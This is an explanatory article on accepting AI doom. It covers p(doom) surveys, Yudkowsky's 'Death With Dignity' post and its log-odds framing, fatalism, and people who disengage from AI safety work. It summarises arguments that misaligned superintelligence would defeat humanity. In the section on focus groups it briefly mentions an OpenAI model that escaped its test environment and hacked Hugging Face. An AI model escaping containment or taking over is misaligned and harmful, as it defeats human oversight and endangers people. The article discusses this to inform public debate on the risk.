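# Fatalism, disengagement and reckless desperation as ways that accepting AI doom goes wrong

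## What it means to accept AI doom

AI doom is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, caused by advanced artificial intelligence. People who work on the technology or worry about it often give the probability of doom as a percentage, called p(doom), with estimates ranging from a fraction of 1% to above 99%. Accepting AI doom means sincerely holding a high p(doom) and no longer avoiding the thought of it. A person can do this without being certain that doom will happen or approving of it.

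Accepting AI doom can still go badly. Some people may decide that nothing they do matters. Others may drop work they still think important, stop planning for old age, or start to consider gambles and crimes they would otherwise reject. A high estimate of the probability of doom does not by itself justify any of this. Each conclusion needs a further premise, which is easy to miss.

### Why some people expect it

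The best-known statement of the case for AI doom is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the danger, and Soares is its president. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book and sets out its reasoning.

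The argument starts with AI companies, some of whose executives openly plan to build superintelligence, a system that would outdo every human at almost every mental task. They stand to earn a great deal if they succeed, and no physical law rules it out. But engineers build such a system by running an optimisation process over trillions of words, which adjusts billions of numbers until they produce good output. They do not write its behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software, and nobody can tell how the finished system works by reading the numbers.

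Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a system to succeed also tends to give it goals, in the sense that a chess program behaves as if it wants to win, but that nobody can guarantee which goals it will get. Evolution, similarly, selected humans for survival and reproduction, and they ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humans, and it would beat them in any conflict because it could think far faster than they do and copy itself in minutes. Engineers could not count on a second attempt, since the decisive failure might appear only once the system was strong enough to do the damage.

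Kraus takes the argument seriously but denies that it is conclusive. He asks how hard alignment (getting an AI system's goals to match what people intend) will be, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what will happen in the years before anyone builds one. Engineers, unlike evolution, can pause, test and correct their work. Weaker AI systems might help align stronger ones. Tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would make a takeover harder, and public alarm might lead governments to intervene early.

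People who differ only moderately on each of those questions can end up very far apart on the overall probability of doom. As a rough calculation, suppose doom requires all three to go badly. Someone who gives each a 90% chance of going badly, assuming the previous ones have, arrives at 73%. At 50% each, the total is 12.5%, and at 20% each, it is below 1%. Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Reaching that figure this way requires about 99.8% on every question.

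### How high people put it

The broadest evidence comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who publish at the leading AI venues, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 1,321 who answered a version of the question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

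The same group repeated that survey a year later, as AI Impacts announced in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reports the researchers' estimates of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or permanent loss of control: 1% at the 25th percentile, 10% at the median and 25% at the 75th. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view is a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". That slightly overstates the result, because the 10% Hanania reports also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

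Answers also varied widely in smaller polls from autumn 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews polled in October, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, while nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. When the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about doom before 2050, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg said 60–80%, others called the evidence very weak, and a third group declined to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The results depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, which reflects who attends such events more than the risk from AI.

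Professional forecasters tend to give lower estimates, though on a different question. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Extinction would require far more deaths, so its chance should be smaller still, but these estimates also leave out a takeover in which few people died.

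Staff at the AI companies have become much more open about how likely they think AI is to wipe out humanity. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could do so before the decade is over. His post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The notes to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams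 of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, said in an interview that a 10% chance of AI doom within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Soares's estimate, like Yudkowsky's, is near the top of the range. He told Scripps News that everyone dying is "the most likely outcome" (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

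The sceptics have different reasons. TVW reported that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks talk of an AI takeover is overblown and is more afraid of centralised control of AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody can test the prediction, and a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a virus is much harder than designing one, because the sequence, temperature and order all have to be right, and the attempt will most likely fail. Xing's point applies to only one of the several routes to extinction that Soares and others have in mind. Khlaaf's is a good reason to distrust the precision of the 99.5% estimate, but it doesn't justify an estimate near zero.

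### The "Death With Dignity" post

Yudkowsky had reached his pessimism well before the book. On 1 April 2022 he published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should work to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. For example, research into reading the insides of AI systems might at best let somebody warn the managers of the project that was about to destroy the world, and the managers would go ahead anyway. He still thought this a better end than one in which nobody had tried to look.

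Some readers took Yudkowsky's post for a joke because of its date and its ending, in which an imaginary questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's prank and is told "Why, of course!" Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied in a comment that he said Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed. He explained that only the title and that last answer were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's sincere view, if loosely phrased in places. For instance, Yudkowsky did not mean his "0%" for humanity's chances literally. MIRI had no such strategy, had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to think in these terms. Its researchers were not all equally pessimistic either. When Bensinger surveyed them a year earlier, the five who replied gave risk estimates of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

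The post addressed a problem of motivation. When the chance of survival is tiny, Yudkowsky wrote, doubling it only takes it "from 0% to 0%", and few people can keep working for that. He had fought hardest when he thought the odds were near even, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time partly off. So he proposed a different unit of progress. Dignity, he said, is measured on humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, then

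log odds = log2(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction in brackets is the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Even odds give a log odds of 0, and each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or one bit. A bit is worth very different amounts of probability depending on the starting point:

| Chance of survival | Log odds (bits) | Chance after gaining one bit | Gain in percentage points |
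|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The chance of survival plotted against log odds forms an S-shaped curve, the logistic success curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope is about 17 percentage points per bit at a 50% chance of survival and about 0.7 at 1%. Yudkowsky thought humanity was far down the flat part on the left, where hard work hardly changes the percentage. Measured in log odds, the same work counts as much there as anywhere else on the curve, and people's contributions add up. If enough people contributed enough bits, humanity would reach the steep part and perhaps survive, though he told readers not to set their hearts on it.

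He also argued that the attitude keeps people truthful and away from unethical schemes. Readers disagreed about whether his wording would inspire people or make them give up.

A drawback of the new unit is that gains in log odds are not proportional to the number of lives saved. Raising the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point saves the same number of people in expectation whether it starts from 50% or from 1%, but it adds about 24 times as many bits in the second case. Probability and log odds always rank actions the same way if the actions have known effects and the same starting point, so in those cases the new unit changes how the work feels but not which action is better. The two scales can disagree about gambles, whose effects are uncertain.

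### Belief, influence and resignation

A person who says they have accepted doom may mean that they hold a high p(doom), that they can do very little about it, or that they are resigned and have stopped hoping or trying for anything else. The first two are factual claims, one about how likely doom is and the other about how much the person's own actions would lower that probability. Resignation is an attitude, so no survey result can make it correct.

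Some people have one of these without the others. Soares thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, yet he campaigns for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. In his post, Yudkowsky answers "Don't be ridiculous" to the question of whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and giving up the fight. People with lower estimates can be resigned too. Coxon's appeal to his former colleagues asked whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'", and a researcher with a p(doom) of 10% can think that as easily as one at 90%.

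Having little influence is not enough reason to disengage either. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than mathematicians can. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why even a small contribution may still be worth making. If mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, or more than eight thousand for each of a thousand mathematicians. The weak point of this argument is the 0.1%, which nobody has measured.

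Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. A high p(doom) leads to fatalism only if one also assumes that no available action changes the probability. A p(doom) of 95% is compatible with 94% if people act and 96% if they do not. Some of the most alarming estimates are even conditional on what people do. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation and no slowdown, and the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins with "If". Forlini complained that Coxon told the public how bad things were and hardly anything about what to do. A warning like that makes it very easy to assume that no action would help.

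Disengagement means stopping work on a problem one still thinks important because one expects to fail. It does not require fatalism, since a person can accept that their work helps a little and still quit. They quit either because they think effort is worth making only when success is likely, or because they judge that their time would do more good elsewhere. Gowers's sum counts against the first reason but not the second, which may well be right for a particular person.

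Live-now reasoning is the argument that a probably short future justifies putting present enjoyment ahead of long-term plans. It depends on when doom is expected. Irving's 50% estimate has no date, so nobody can use it to decide whether to pay into a pension. If the risk is the same each year, a 10% chance of doom within a decade is about 1% a year, while a 70% chance within three years is about 33% a year. Under the first estimate, a person has a 90% chance of still being alive in ten years and needing the money.

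A desperate gamble is a high-risk action that someone justifies by saying that all is otherwise lost. The person goes beyond accepting doom by rounding a small chance of survival down to nothing, which makes any scheme look worth trying. But suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a plan has one chance in a thousand of saving everyone but halves the remaining chance if it fails. The plan lowers the chance of survival from 1% to about 0.6%, not counting anyone it hurts along the way.

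## Fatalism: from "probably" to "nothing I do matters"

Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. It is easy to confuse with pessimism, the expectation of a bad outcome, and with determinism, the belief that earlier causes fix every event, including human decisions. A person can hold either view without being a fatalist. A pessimistic doctor still treats the patient because treatment improves the odds, and if the patient recovers, a determinist can count the doctor's decision among the causes. Some fatalists are optimists, sure that engineers will solve every problem and that no law or protest could affect this.

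So the step from "AI will probably kill us" to "nothing I do matters" needs an argument of its own.

### The idle argument

The oldest argument for fatalism uses no facts about the world at all. Cicero reports it in *On Fate*, which he wrote in 44 BC. Philosophers called it the idle argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing whatever in life. His example is a sick person wondering whether to send for a doctor:

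1. If fate has settled that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you send for a doctor.
2. If fate has settled that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you send for a doctor.
3. Fate has settled one or the other.
4. So there is no point in sending for a doctor.

Cicero points out that the argument works just as well without fate, as long as one of the two predictions, "you will recover" or "you will not", is already true. In the AI version, either AI will kill us or it won't. If it will, campaigning won't stop it, and if it won't, campaigning is unnecessary.

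Cicero also gives the reply of Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC. Chrysippus thought that fate settles everything, so he accepted step 3 and objected to steps 1 and 2. He argued that some events will happen whatever else does, but others happen only together with something else. Even if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he won't have one without sleeping with a woman. Even if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he can't do so without an opponent. In the same way, fate may have settled that the patient will send for a doctor and recover as a result.

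The idle argument slides from "it will happen" to "it would happen whatever anyone did". If humanity survives, that may be because enough people campaigned for a treaty, in which case it would not have survived without them.

Chrysippus's reply shows that a settled outcome can depend on what people do, but not that any particular outcome does. If astronomers found a huge comet ten days from impact, a citizen could reasonably stop writing to the government and go home to their family. Whether AI doom is more like the comet or the illness depends on facts about AI and the people who build it. Modern fatalists claim to have such facts. They say that doom is too likely for effort to make a difference, that one person's contribution is too small to matter, or that someone else will build the system anyway.

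### When doom looks too likely for effort to count

Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival and one person's work raises it to 1.0001%. The increase is one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 lives saved in expectation (8,000,000,000 × 0.000001). This figure is an average over a million cases, and the work changes nothing in 999,999 of them and saves everybody in the other one.

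The same increase from 50% would also be worth 8,000 lives, so a high p(doom) does not by itself make effort worthless. Yudkowsky's remark that doubling a tiny chance takes it "from 0% to 0%" depends on rounding. Doubling a 0.1% chance is worth 8 million lives, and doubling a chance of one in a million is worth 8,000. One reader commented on his post that they would look for ways to prevent the catastrophe unless the probability of success was literally 0%, in which case they would probably go into art.

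A low chance of survival can still make each piece of work count for less, because the logistic success curve is so flat there. The contribution that takes 1% to 1.0001% adds about 0.00015 bits to humanity's log odds. Here is what the same 0.00015 bits would be worth from other starting points:

| Chance of survival beforehand | Expected lives from the same contribution |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80 |
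| 0.1% | 810 |
| 1% | 8,000 |
| 10% | 73,000 |
| 50% | 202,000 |
| 90% | 73,000 |
| 99% | 8,000 |

So the fatalist is partly right. Someone whose estimate of survival falls from 50% to 1% should conclude that their work is worth about a twenty-fifth of what they thought. But 8,000 lives would still be an extraordinary result for one career. The curve is equally flat at both ends, so if its flatness excuses a pessimist who puts doom at 99%, it also excuses an optimist who puts it at 1%. All of this assumes that a piece of work adds the same number of bits whatever humanity's starting odds of survival, which nobody has tested.

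Measuring progress in log odds helps with motivation because a researcher who learns that the odds have worsened can still feel that today's work achieved as much as yesterday's. Measuring it in expected lives doesn't help in this way, because the value of the same work changes with the probability of survival. Someone choosing between AI safety and malaria prevention has to compare lives, since malaria prevention saves people but adds hardly anything to the log odds of humanity's survival. Yudkowsky accepted that work matters more in periods when the curve looks steeper.

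### When one person's share looks too small

In the example above, one person's work was worth 8,000 lives. Gowers's calculation gives about the same figure for each of a thousand mathematicians, but many people would doubt that their own work could be worth nearly that much. They may agree that governments could prevent doom and still think that they personally can't do anything.

Ordinary Americans seem to think that humanity can reduce the risk of extinction, but that individuals can do less about it than governments or companies. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 of them whether humanity could do anything to reduce the risk at least slightly, and 92.4% said yes. Another 251 rated how far various groups could reduce the risk if they wanted to, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments averaged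 5.78, companies 4.87, social movements 3.99 and typical individual citizens 3.04. The samples were small, and the questions covered extinction from any cause.

Rating social movements so far above typical citizens is odd, since movements consist mostly of typical citizens. If no member had any effect, the movement wouldn't either. One member's effect is usually invisible because many collective efforts do nothing until they reach some threshold.

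Suppose a treaty would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, which is worth 80 million lives in expectation, and a government will sign it once enough people write letters. Nobody knows how many letters it will take, and any number up to a million is equally likely. One more letter then has a one-in-a-million chance of tipping the decision, so it is worth 80 lives in expectation. The numbers are made up, and someone who knows the government ignores its mail should use zero instead. But a fatalist has to show that every action open to them is worth zero, including giving money, joining a campaign, voting and changing jobs, which is much harder than showing that one letter is useless.

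### Should such small chances govern a life?

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still object to letting it decide what they do. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in humanity's chance of survival, and multiplying almost any guess by 8 billion lives gives an impressive number. Counting people who have not been born yet makes it far bigger.

Philosophers call an extreme case of this problem Pascal's mugging. In a 2009 story by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a fantastic reward the next day. The mugger is almost certainly lying, but he can always promise a reward big enough to outweigh Pascal's doubt. Anyone who reasons this way will end up serving whoever describes the highest stakes.

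The mugger's promised reward is wildly unlikely, whereas many AI researchers put the chance of AI doom at 5% or 10%, and some put it much higher. Only the individual's share in preventing doom is tiny, and people accept tiny shares in serious matters all the time, for instance when they vote or inspect one of the many thousands of parts in an aircraft.

Ignoring every chance below some cut-off also has awkward results. If each of Gowers's thousand mathematicians rounds their own contribution down to zero, nobody acts, and they don't save the lives they could have saved together. The sceptic can answer that the cut-off should apply to the whole group's effort, not to each member's. That is sensible, but a sceptic who accepts it can no longer claim that one person's share is too small to count.

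The complaint about measurement is harder to answer, because even the direction of the effect may be unknown. Work meant to prevent doom can bring it closer, for example if it helps companies build stronger systems sooner. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of raising humanity's chance of survival by two in a million and a 45% chance of lowering it by the same amount. In expectation, it saves 1,600 lives. If the percentages are reversed, it loses 1,600. Someone who can't tell which of these is the case doesn't know whether to do the work at all.

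That is a good reason to prefer work whose effects one can trace, and to distrust anyone who quotes the 8,000 as a measurement. But it doesn't support fatalism, because "exactly zero" is also an unmeasured estimate, and a far more precise one than "somewhere around one in a million".

Most people don't seem to decide by expected value. In an experiment with 568 Americans, Coleman and colleagues found that 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value did not change how much priority people gave to preventing extinction. The training included the example of an unlikely volcanic eruption worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. In one of their surveys, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's top priority. These results could reflect a mistake or a reasonable dislike of staking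 a great deal on small chances.

### When someone else will build it anyway

Yudkowsky's post includes a strong version of this argument. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic understood the danger and both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

The same post also shows what is wrong with relying on it. The managers ignore the warning about their own system partly because rival projects are close behind, and partly because they think that if the gloomy prophecies are true, nobody can do anything anyway. These managers are fatalists who control the system, so their fatalism helps to cause the disaster. They are like Cicero's patient, who dies because he thought it pointless to send for a doctor.

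The argument works best for a single employee. If an engineer turns down a job at an AI company, the company will probably hire the next candidate, and the refusal changes only as much as the two engineers differ. The argument is much weaker for a whole industry. Suppose three companies would each stop if the other two did. Each is right that stopping alone would achieve little, but an agreement among them would stop all three. The same reasoning supports an international treaty like the one Soares campaigns for. The fatalist can reply that no such agreement will ever happen, but that is a prediction about politics, and people who believe it make it more likely to come true.

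The argument also treats a one-year delay as if it made no difference. If 8 billion people live one more year, that is as much life as 100 million people living to 80. Researchers and governments would also have another year to work. Some people in the industry conclude from the same premise that they must build the AI first, but that is a gamble and not fatalism, since they think their own actions matter a great deal.

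### Do people who think it is hopeless do less?

Most of the evidence on this kind of fatalism comes from climate change. The climate scientist Michael Mann wrote in 2021 that "doomism", the belief that catastrophic warming is now inevitable, arguably threatens climate action more than outright denial does.

Mayer and Smith (2019) tested the idea with two cross-national surveys of over 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and more willing to pay to address the problem. People who believed it was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay, and the link between seeing danger and acting also varied with this belief. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. Someone who doesn't want to pay more for energy may decide that it is too late because that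 gives them an excuse not to.

*Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction* reports an experiment in which some participants received information suggesting that climate change is intractable and others received neutral information. Those who saw the discouraging information rated the problem as less tractable and were more reluctant to act in climate-friendly ways, while the other attitudes measured did not differ significantly. The experiment is evidence that hopelessness can cause inaction, but it does not justify the researchers' conclusion that people are not using hopelessness as an excuse, since some may be doing that as well.

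A much larger trial, in 63 countries, gave mixed results. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* lists its outcomes as belief in climate change, support for nine policies such as higher carbon taxes, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tree-planting task. The researchers reported in Scientific American that "doom and gloom" messages had no effect on beliefs or policy support. The messages reduced tree-planting effort but made people more willing to share information. Several of the messages in the trial reduced tree planting, so helplessness may not fully explain the drop.

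A survey of 418 people in the UK found no link between feeling helpless and either supporting climate policy or taking climate action. More fear and less dread went with more support for policy, but no emotion predicted action. This was one small survey of passing emotions, and feeling helpless is not quite the same as believing that nothing can be done. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered a larger experiment on Americans' expectations of climate change and the long-term future, and plan to finish it in January 2027.

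Research on belief in the end of the world separates expecting doom from feeling unable to affect it. Nearly a third of a national sample of 1,409 Americans believed the world would end in their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Those who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action against them. Those who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support preventive measures. According to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, Matthew Billet, who led the study, and his colleagues had argued against the assumption that anyone who expects the end will give up. Their results are correlations too, and religious people may differ from others in many ways that affect their politics. Still, the results fit Chrysippus's distinction well, because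 believers in a human-caused apocalypse have something to act on.

Nobody seems to have published an AI equivalent of the climate experiment, in which researchers change people's belief that the problem can be solved and then look at what they do. Existing studies come close in different ways.

An Oxford master's student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or none. All three articles raised support for regulating AI, with no significant differences among them. The frightening article raised people's sense of risk and their support for a six-month pause in development the most. The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about the subject or talk about it. So fear didn't paralyse readers on average, at least straight after reading. Support for regulation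 seemed to depend even more on believing it would work than on fear, which is what one would expect if fatalism discourages action. But the student did not assign that belief at random, tested many things at once, and measured intentions, not behaviour.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, after the talk at the Harvard event, the 89 people who completed both surveys had a median p(doom) of 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority. Few of them can have been thorough fatalists. But they had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and agreeing with a statement takes no effort.

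*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey that tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw random sets of four messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers, who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and find an AI takeover too abstract. The survey did not test any of these explanations, or fatalism. It also only ranked messages against each other, so an extinction message could come last and still prompt more action than no message.

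In their focus groups, attitudes to job loss were closer to fatalism. People cared a lot about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In the researchers' earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents tended to see AI as something that happens to them.

The order in which a message presents AI risks may matter as well. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one message won support for safety guardrails from all four groups. That message started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and only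 then came to future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how the public would react, and participants did not have to do anything afterwards.

In other experiments, stories about AI risk made 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia more worried, especially if the stories had individual victims, according to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Three experiments with 10,800 people in total, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, suggest that hearing about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms such as bias. Neither result shows whether worried people go on to act. Researchers already have survey questions about powerlessness, such as "because of AI, do you feel powerless?" in *Suspicious of AI*, but that study was about belief in conspiracy theories and did not ask whether people who felt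 powerless had stopped voting, giving money or writing to their representatives.

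## Disengagement: giving up the work

People who think their work helps a little may still give it up, and outsiders can easily confuse this disengagement with other reasons for leaving. An AI alignment researcher who resigns has disengaged if she still thinks AI doom matters but is leaving because she expects the effort to fail. She may instead be exhausted and plan to return after a rest, or she may be changing strategy by joining a treaty campaign that she thinks has a better chance than research. She might also move to malaria prevention because she would save more lives there, or resign publicly to warn people about her employer.

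Real motives overlap. If growing pessimism about AI made working on malaria look better, the researcher has disengaged from AI, and she may well be right to. She can test her motives by asking whether she would stay if humanity's chance of survival were 50%. If she would still leave, she is leaving mainly because she is tired or wants a different life, not because of her p(doom).

### Cases that look like giving up

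Yudkowsky gave two reasons in his 2022 post for easing off. He was burned out, having never meant to work at full effort forever, and he thought that if the world was ending and he couldn't stop it, he could be a little kind to himself. The second is a reason to disengage rather than just to rest. But he cut back without stopping, and told readers that anyone who fights slightly longer dies with slightly more dignity. In March 2023 he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the book with Soares followed in 2025.

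MIRI gave up on a method. It began a large new programme of alignment research in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had largely failed and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research.

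Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said he and his colleagues had become even less hopeful about a technical solution, while the public and politicians were taking their warnings more seriously than they had expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of looked even less likely to. He expected to fail but kept working in another way, so this was a change of strategy rather than disengagement.

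According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, by the end of 2025 MIRI had about seven people working on communications, a separate team drafting an international agreement, and a small amount of technical alignment research. It spent about $7.1 million that year. The appeal also called the situation "not hopeless", but the staff and spending are better evidence that MIRI had not given up the work, since charities have a reason to sound hopeful when they ask for money.

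A member of MIRI's staff dissented from the change in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that in the longer run research was what MIRI did best. One reader predicted that the change would not influence politics and would put people off technical research. The reader offered no evidence, but the worry is reasonable, because outsiders may think a well-known group has given up when it changes strategy.

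Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest. He had worked on pre-training, the long first stage of building a language model, so he was leaving work he thought dangerous, not work that might prevent doom. Forlini reports that he gave up his Anthropic shares not long before the company's expected stock market listing. He also began a round of media interviews on the day he posted his warning. He would have had little reason to do either if he had thought the cause lost.

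Protest has drawbacks too. The journalist Taylor Lorenz complained that Coxon gave no specific instances of negligence that anyone could correct. Forlini agreed but thought Coxon's example might make it easier for other researchers to speak up. Someone who resigns also loses the chance to argue from inside the company. This matters more for a safety researcher than it did for Coxon, because the company may hire someone less worried as a replacement.

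People who leave because they think the cause is lost have little reason to announce it, so they are hard to find. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an essay from summer 2026, describes a fairly close case, though nothing in the account suggests that the person had decided humanity was doomed. They arrived at a summer residency already well connected in AI safety and fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in it. They burned out quickly, moved back toward a more conventional career and dropped some of the AI safety work they had been doing before. The writer, who was on the same residency, thought workload alone didn't explain it. The person already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and in the San Francisco Bay Area their colleagues, housemates and friends all talked about AI.

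### Does talk of dying make people give up?

On one reading, Yudkowsky wrote his post to prevent disengagement. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* considers someone who cares about human survival but thinks nothing they can do has a decent chance of securing it. People in this position often do nothing to help, and instead lie in bed depressed or spend a big technology salary on short-term pleasures.

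The summary's author sees three ways out. The person could change their psychology so that long odds stop discouraging them, which would be ideal but is very hard. They could persuade themselves that the odds are good, but the false belief would affect their other judgements and lead them to make bad predictions about AI. Or they could change their goal from "humanity survives" to "I raise the log odds that humanity survives", which they can achieve even if humanity doesn't survive. The author reads Yudkowsky as recommending a change of goal because it distorts a person's decisions less than the false belief would.

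Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on the risks of AI, accepted the strategy but objected to its name. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he reported that an internet search for "dying with dignity" brought up results about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. The phrase made him think of somebody peaceful who had stopped fighting. He preferred "playing to your outs", a card player's term for acting to benefit from the few events that could still win a losing game.

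As evidence that gloom does harm, Ladish cited a conversation in which a leading alignment researcher told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of how all their plans would fail had hurt their motivation. This is a second-hand report about one unnamed person, and Ladish said he was unsure how large the effect was. It also has little to do with the word "dying". Yudkowsky's low opinion of the plans discouraged the researcher, and Yudkowsky would have held that opinion even if he had chosen a more cheerful slogan.

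Readers of the original post reacted in opposite ways. One called the goal "tantamount to giving up" and doubted that they would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for the future they wanted. Another wrote that the post, together with a report on a technical alignment proposal, had convinced them that nobody knew what to do, so they would now try to solve alignment themselves. They planned to start with four days of thinking and expected the work to remain a hobby. Two more said they had reacted much like this second reader, and one of them had decided to reorganise their life. These comments don't show which reaction was more common, because a reader who quietly gave up would probably not have left a comment.

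Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, answered that people's minds work differently. He said that refusing to think in terms of dying can make people lose touch with how bad the odds are, while adopting Yudkowsky's framing can make them lose motivation. He advised people to try several framings and keep whichever worked for them, and said he wouldn't recommend "death with dignity" to everyone. Ladish was very confident that the phrase was bad for him, but much less confident that people in general should replace it with his own.

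Bensinger's advice works for someone choosing a private motto, but a slogan that a well-known researcher publishes also reaches the people it depresses. One commenter on Ladish's post thought Yudkowsky had in mind a soldier who fights to the end, and suggested "die fighting with dignity" instead. That wording would remove the association with assisted dying, but it would still be gloomy.

Another commenter defended the idea of dignity on practical grounds. If every plan seems to have a 0% chance of working, comparing the chances won't help anyone choose. A person may still feel that one plan is more dignified than another, and so pick the better one. This works only if the plans that feel more dignified tend to be the ones that help more, which nobody has tested.

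A member of Scientist Rebellion, a climate protest group, reported that paralysing depression had become one of the main threats to the group's activism. They said the group had greatly reduced burnout by treating mental health as a problem to solve, for instance by asking which useful actions members found energising. They also said optimism had proved unnecessary. This is one activist's account, but it suggests that having useful work people can bear to keep doing matters more than whether slogans are gloomy or hopeful.

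### Burnout and distress

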